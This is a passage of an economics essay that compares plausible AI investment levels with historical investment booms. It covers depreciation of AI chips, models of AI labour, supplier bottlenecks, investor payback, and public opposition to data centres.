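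Either share would be extraordinary by historical standards. Total investment has typically been about 22 percent of GDP in advanced economies and about 25 percent in most emerging economies. The planner in GATE would spend roughly that much on AI alone in the first year. If other investment continued as before, the total would approach 50 percent of output, which is above the peaks that Singapore and China took decades to reach. Among the historical cases, the closest to such a jump is China's Great Leap Forward, which raised the accumulation rate by 19 percentage points in two years.

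Potlogea and Ho doubt the number themselves. They write that it isn't "entirely clear" why investment in the model is so far above actual spending. Investors may expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, automating physical work may cost more than the model assumes, or people may be slow to believe in a very different future. They also accept that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see, and they consider its standard forecast of 23 percent economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Even so, they think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development might do.

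The technical paper lists further gaps in GATE. The model has no competing companies and no prices, wages or interest rates, and its extra cost for rapid expansion may not fully capture shortages of electricity or chip factories. The absence of interest rates matters most for a comparison with historical investment rates. GATE's planner can reduce everyone's consumption without having to persuade lenders. In a real economy, an attempt to invest another 24 percent of output would drive interest rates up sharply, and many projects would stop being worthwhile long before households had given up that much consumption.

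Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work in the opposite direction, using what investors have spent to infer what they must expect. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. These are shares of the whole economy, not of investment, so they aren't comparable to GATE's 24 percent, but the range shows that the spending so far is consistent with very different futures.

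## Why computing equipment may have a different limit from factories and housing

A country that invests 10 percent of its GDP in AI servers gives up as much consumption as one that invests 10 percent in apartment blocks, but it ends up with far less capital because servers lose value much faster than buildings. Servers may still avoid the diminishing returns that slowed the Soviet economy, because AI can do some of the work that machines used to need people for. But only a few companies can supply the equipment, and other companies will buy it only if they expect a profit.

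### Replacement takes most of the money

The formula from Solow's model works for a single kind of capital as well as for all capital together:

K/Y = i / (g + d)

Here i is the share of GDP that goes into one kind of capital, K is the value of the stock, g is the growth rate of GDP and d is the depreciation rate. The table assumes that spending is 10 percent of GDP and that GDP grows 5 percent a year. Its last column shows how much of the stock would be left if spending stopped for five years.

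| Depreciation, % a year | Example | Stock, % of GDP | Replacement, % of spending | Left after five years, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Buildings | 125 | 37.5 | 86 |
| 7 | Average US capital outside AI | 83 | 58 | 70 |
| 25 | AI equipment | 33 | 83 | 24 |
| 50 | AI equipment, pessimistic case | 18 | 91 | 3 |

Wachter and Wachter use rates of 7 and 25 percent. At 25 percent, five-sixths of the spending only replaces the value that the existing stock loses, and the remaining sixth lets the stock grow as fast as GDP. The stock also stops gaining on GDP much sooner. Starting from nothing, it gets halfway to its final level in a little over two years, compared with almost nine years for buildings.

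Fast depreciation reduces the amount of capital that a given level of spending can maintain, but it doesn't reduce the share of GDP that is worth spending. The golden-rule limit equals capital's share of income whatever the depreciation rate is. For private investors, short lives even make a given spending share easier to justify. If they require a return of 15 percent a year, a dollar of buildings has to earn 18 cents a year and a dollar of servers 40 cents, but the same spending maintains a much smaller stock of servers. If spending stayed at 10 percent of GDP indefinitely, buildings would have to earn 22.5 percent of GDP and servers only 13.3 percent.

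Wachter and Wachter find something similar when they lower their depreciation rate for AI equipment from 25 to 15 percent. Long-run investment hardly changes, because companies that spend less on replacement choose to own more equipment. The lower rate allows for the building and its power supply, which make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus and last much longer than the servers.

The larger drawback is that computing equipment loses its value quickly. China will still have most of its railways in 2040 even if it never builds another, while a country that stopped buying servers would see the ones it had lose three quarters of their value in five years. The advantage is that a glut of servers would shrink quickly, whereas Japan had too much capital for decades after its boom.

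These figures measure the stock in money, which understates how much computing a country would have. Suppose a dollar buys 35 percent more computing each year. A year-old chip is then worth at most 74 percent of its original price, even if it works perfectly, because a new chip with the same computing power costs that much. If spending grows by 5 percent a year, the computing power bought grows by 42 percent a year. If companies switch off their chips after eight years, replacing them takes only about 6 percent of the computing power bought that year. The value of the stock can therefore level off at a third of GDP while its capacity keeps growing by about 40 percent a year.

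### How long AI chips last

Companies choose the useful life over which they spread a chip's cost. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 a year over eight, so a longer assumed life raises reported profits. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six, and Meta has lengthened it from four to 5.5. Amazon also increased it to six, but in 2025 cut it to five for part of its fleet because AI technology was changing quickly.

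The investor Michael Burry thinks big technology companies depreciate their computing equipment over too many years. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that the fears were overstated, partly because new software also makes older chips faster.

There is little sign that AI chips physically wear out within three years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts their useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the architect knew the failure rate, since someone who did would probably have given it. He points out that Google says it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud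 business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

Replacement records also suggest that GPUs last a long time. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that operators of an American research cluster replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s a year and 0.82 percent of its H100s, the next generation, though the H100 figure covers only 146 days. A much-quoted failure rate of 9 percent is based on interruptions during one of Meta's training runs, and a restart could fix most of them. Google and Microsoft have kept older chips in their clouds for seven to nine years.

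A chip can lose nearly all its value while it still works. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices on eBay up to March 2026. By then, an A100 had lost 84.2 percent of its value since its release in May 2020, and a V100, from 2018, had lost 99.4 percent and sold for about $60. The average loss was 27 percent a year for the A100 and 48 percent for the V100.

The A100's resale price fits a six-year life quite well. A company that bought one at release and wrote it off evenly over six years would have had 3 percent of the cost left on its books in March 2026, when the chip still sold for 16 percent of its original price. But AI chips were scarce in 2026, and scarcity raises used prices. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that resale values won't hold up, because the companies able to run used chips are largely the ones that will be selling them.

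A shortage of chips lengthens their useful life, but a shortage of power shortens it. If a data centre can't get more electricity, an old chip takes up power that a new one would use to do several times as much work.

The dispute over how long servers last matters a great deal for reported profits but not much for the limit on spending. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, convert accounting lives into depreciation rates with the method American statisticians use. By that method, even servers with a six-year life lose about 24 percent of their remaining value each year. In the example with 5 percent growth, replacement takes about 85 percent of spending if servers last six years and 89 percent if they last four.

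AI models lose value far faster than the chips they run on. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The drop in share overstates the drop in income, because total spending on the marketplace was growing about twelvefold a year. It is also unusually easy for OpenRouter's customers to switch models. Even so, an AI company that stopped training new models would soon have trouble paying for its servers.

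### Net investment in China and the United States

Most AI spending in 2026 still adds to the stock of computing equipment, because that stock is young and growing fast. If equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, the spending figures in Wachter and Wachter imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle started the year with equipment worth about $900 billion. They planned to spend $755 billion in 2026, of which about $220 billion, or 30 percent, would replace lost value. The rest would bring the stock to about $1.4 trillion, and keeping it there would cost around $360 billion a year.

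Replacing old servers will take a larger share of spending once growth slows. In the long run, a country growing by 5 percent a year that spent 10 percent of its GDP on servers would add a net 1.7 percent of GDP a year to its capital stock. McKinsey puts China's net investment outside housing at 23 percent of GDP. To match that, the same country would have to spend 138 percent of its GDP on servers.

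American net investment on the same measure peaked at about 6 percent of GDP in 2000 and has stayed between 3 and 4 percent since 2010. McKinsey finds that technology investment rose by half in the three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many other kinds declined.

If AI equipment keeps displacing longer-lived assets, the same gross investment rate will support a less valuable capital stock. Suppose an economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year shifts investment worth 5 percent of GDP each year from average assets to AI equipment. Its capital stock would eventually be worth less than it otherwise would have been, by an amount equal to about 34 percent of GDP.

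China has 1.7 times as much productive capital relative to GDP as the United States or the European Union, and McKinsey calculates that it gets about 40 percent less value from each unit. China could build up that much because roads and buildings last for decades. Servers need replacing much sooner and can't accumulate in the same way, so overspending on them would show up mostly as high replacement costs.

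### Capital that does the work of labour

Soviet factories ran short of people to operate their new machines. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that AI could remove this constraint. If AI can do everything a worker does, companies can add workers by buying more computing equipment. Doubling both machines and AI workers then doubles output, so returns to capital need not fall. If the extra workers also produce new ideas, output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu considered growth of 30 percent a year plausible under these conditions, but did not think high confidence was justified.

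Adding AI labour to the usual growth model shows how the effect builds up. Suppose capital earns a third of income and one unit of AI labour replaces one unit of human labour. The table shows what happens when all capital, including computing equipment, doubles while the number of people stays the same.

| Share of all labour that AI provides, % | Rise in output, % |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26 |
| 10 | 34 |
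| 50 | 65 |
| 90 | 93 |
| 100 | 100 |

If AI provides 10 percent of labour, returns to investment diminish almost as fast as they do without AI. They improve a lot only once AI does most of the work. Even then, adding only computing equipment would bring diminishing returns, because AI workers need factories, vehicles and electricity as people do. If AI provided all the labour and the economy doubled only its computing equipment, output would rise by 59 percent.

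The main objection is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. A drug company may design molecules a hundred times faster and still have to wait for clinical trials. Wachter and Wachter cite a version of this argument by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, in which intelligence and physical work depend on each other, so growth from AI eventually reaches a limit.

Weitzman's production function for Soviet industry provides a way to estimate the limit on output. Suppose AI labour becomes unlimited in some tasks, people still have to do the others, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of tasks is 0.4, about what Weitzman found for capital and labour. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, as a multiple of its starting level, ignoring any shortage of land, energy or other capital.

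| Tasks AI can do, % of labour income | If displaced workers don't move | If they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 4.6 | 46 |

Bottlenecks therefore impose a tight limit if AI can do only a third or half of the work. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is so far away that an economy could invest heavily for many years before reaching it. The elasticity is a guess, since nobody has measured how well AI's output can substitute for the work that people would still do.

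Sales figures from 2025 and 2026 show no general shortage of uses for more computing. Zhang and colleagues find that the weekly volume of text that models processed through OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens (word fragments) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The price of a given level of ability fell by about 70 percent a year, yet revenue roughly tripled each year at OpenAI and rose about 4.5-fold at Anthropic. If customers were running out of uses for AI, they should have spent less on it as prices fell.

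The same data suggest that demand for better models varies by task. About half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming, where a leading model loses half its share in nine weeks. In translation, models do not lose share as they age, apparently because older models translate well enough for most customers that a more capable one adds little.

Investment outside AI is a more direct test of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Plentiful AI labour should make factories and other equipment more profitable, just as an influx of workers would, so companies should invest more in them. McKinsey has not found a broader investment revival in the United States. This is evidence against AI having replaced labour on a large scale so far, although high interest rates may also have discouraged other investment. Wachter and Wachter likewise find that the productivity data do not yet show the boom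 they see in the investment data.

AI's ability to replace labour could raise the limit on spending more than any other difference between computing equipment and factories or housing, but the evidence that it has already done so is weak.

### A few suppliers

China spread its investment over property, transport, energy and dozens of manufacturing industries, so no single supplier had to grow by several percent of GDP. AI spending depends on far fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and three companies make nearly all the specialised memory.

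If the United States spent 10 percent of its GDP on AI, it would spend about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three times what the world is investing in AI in 2026. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 77 gigawatts of new data centres every year. Running continuously, they would use about 16 percent as much electricity as the country now produces, and the next year's would need as much again. Less new power would be needed later, as more of the money went on new chips for existing buildings.

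Computing equipment has so far arrived quickly. The value of servers, network equipment and software on Microsoft's books rose by 44 percent in the nine months to March 2026, according to filings collected by Wachter and Wachter. Buildings take longer. Over the same period, the leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $93 billion to $197 billion, with start dates as late as 2031.

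Part of the growth in AI spending comes from higher prices. When Meta raised its 2026 spending plan by $10 billion, it mainly blamed more expensive components. If customers double their spending while suppliers can deliver only 30 percent more, prices rise by 54 percent. Spending as a share of GDP then rises much faster than the amount of labour, steel and electricity used for AI. The extra money from higher prices goes to suppliers as profit, which their shareholders can spend on other things.

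Reliance on a few suppliers lowers the limit on how fast real investment can grow. It has less effect on how high investment could eventually go, because suppliers can build new chip factories and power stations if they expect the demand to last. If they don't, they will raise prices instead of adding capacity.

### Investors who need a profit

The Soviet government controlled wages, prices and credit, so it was able to keep investing when returns were poor. Private companies have to persuade shareholders and lenders that they will earn a profit. Wachter and Wachter use this difference to infer what AI companies must believe.

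They start with the $155 billion that the five large companies invested in 2022 and assume that it only replaced equipment. At 25 percent depreciation, the companies must have owned equipment worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. Their actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, and the companies catch up in the first year and then replace what wears out. This gives

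productivity gain = (2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

So managers must expect AI to be about 2.7 times as productive as before. With a smaller gain, the investments would lose money.

The model then includes a 50 percent chance of a further gain of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. The last column below is calculated from the model's output figures.

| Scenario | Further gains | AI's share of output, % | GDP added by 2030, % | Later AI investment, $ billion a year | Later AI investment, % of output |
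|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 8 | 5 | 441 | 2 |
| Transformative | 1 | 19 | 20 | 1,186 | 4 |
| Singularity | 2 | 39 | 58 | 3,192 | 8 |

Only the moderate scenario follows from planned spending. The others depend on the 50 percent chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

Even in the moderate scenario, where managers are right about the first gain, annual investment eventually falls to 40 percent of the $1,090 billion projected for 2027, because by then the companies have finished expanding and only need to replace equipment. In the most extreme scenario, AI produces 39 percent of output, but the companies invest only 8 percent of output once they finish expanding.

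That 8 percent may be too low, because in the model, owners of capital receive only a third of the AI sector's income. If AI replaces workers, owners could receive much more. With two-thirds of the income and the same output, they could profitably invest about 16 percent of GDP. This would still be well below the 24 percent that GATE's planner invests in AI in the first year.

Managers may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the spending with the optical-fibre boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers wanted, and note that progress in AI could stall. Competition can lead to overinvestment even if the technology works. If five companies each build enough to serve 40 percent of the market, together they build twice what it needs. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call their productivity estimate an upper bound for these reasons. In their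 June paper, they add that the estimate could be too low if managers are cautious, but warn that if the boom fails to arrive, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

Investors have started to set some limits. Chang (2026) reports in *AI's payback math* that Amazon's spending exceeded the cash its business generated over the 12 months to June 2026, for the first time since 2023. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that an OpenAI funding round fell well short of its $30 billion target. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic has about $895 billion of future spending commitments. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic can pay for them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep providing money.

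A government's power to direct saving hasn't led to more AI spending so far. China saves 42 percent of its GDP, and its government controls much of the country's credit. Yet according to a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), its AI investment has fallen behind America's because the two countries fund it differently. Private investors who expect very large profits are spending more, but they can also stop much sooner than a government if those expectations change.

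### Consent in rich, ageing countries

American voters can object to data centres near their homes, though they have no direct say in how much companies invest. Rike and Buchanan describe strong opposition in the November 2026 elections. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The news site Capital B reports that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

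A company that loses a local vote can build somewhere else, so these votes raise costs and cause delays more than they limit national spending. But they show that people objected even when AI spending was only 1 or 2 percent of GDP and consumption was still growing. Opposition would probably be much stronger if AI spending meant higher taxes or falling living standards.

Rich countries would find it harder than South Korea or Singapore did to lower consumption's share of GDP, because they grow more slowly. If household consumption stays constant, its share of GDP falls from 68 to 60 percent in less than two years at South Korea's former growth rate of 8 percent, but this takes six years at 2 percent growth and almost 13 years at 1 percent.

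Ageing makes it even harder to raise saving. Suppose workers save 20 percent of their income, while pensioners draw on savings to spend 20 percent more than their income. If pensioners receive 20 percent of all household income, total household saving is 12 percent of income. If their share rises to 30 percent, household saving falls to 8 percent, even though neither group has changed its saving rate. South Korea and Singapore raised their saving while the share of children was falling and more of the population was earning.

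Japan and South Korea once invested heavily but now invest far less. McKinsey puts Japan's net productive investment at about 1.5 percent of GDP, down by more than 70 percent, and South Korea's at just under 4 percent, down by about half. Slower growth explains much of the decline. These two countries haven't had reason to invest more, so their history doesn't prove that an ageing country can't.

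AI could also lower consumption's share of GDP without anyone voting for it. If 10 percent of GDP moved from workers who spend 95 percent of their income to owners who spend 20 percent, consumption would fall by 7.5 percent of GDP. Something similar happened in China, where state firms kept much of their profit. In a democracy, voters could choose to tax AI profits and give the money to households, which would reverse part of the fall.

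Faster growth would make all this easier to accept. In the most extreme scenario of Wachter and Wachter, AI raises GDP by 58 percent over seven years. Together with ordinary growth, that would about match South Korea's growth rate during its boom. In the moderate scenario AI adds only 5 percent, too little to make much difference. People who expect to be richer tend to save less now, which pushes up interest rates. Most of the investment must come before the growth, so households or foreign lenders would have to finance it while incomes were still rising at the old pace.
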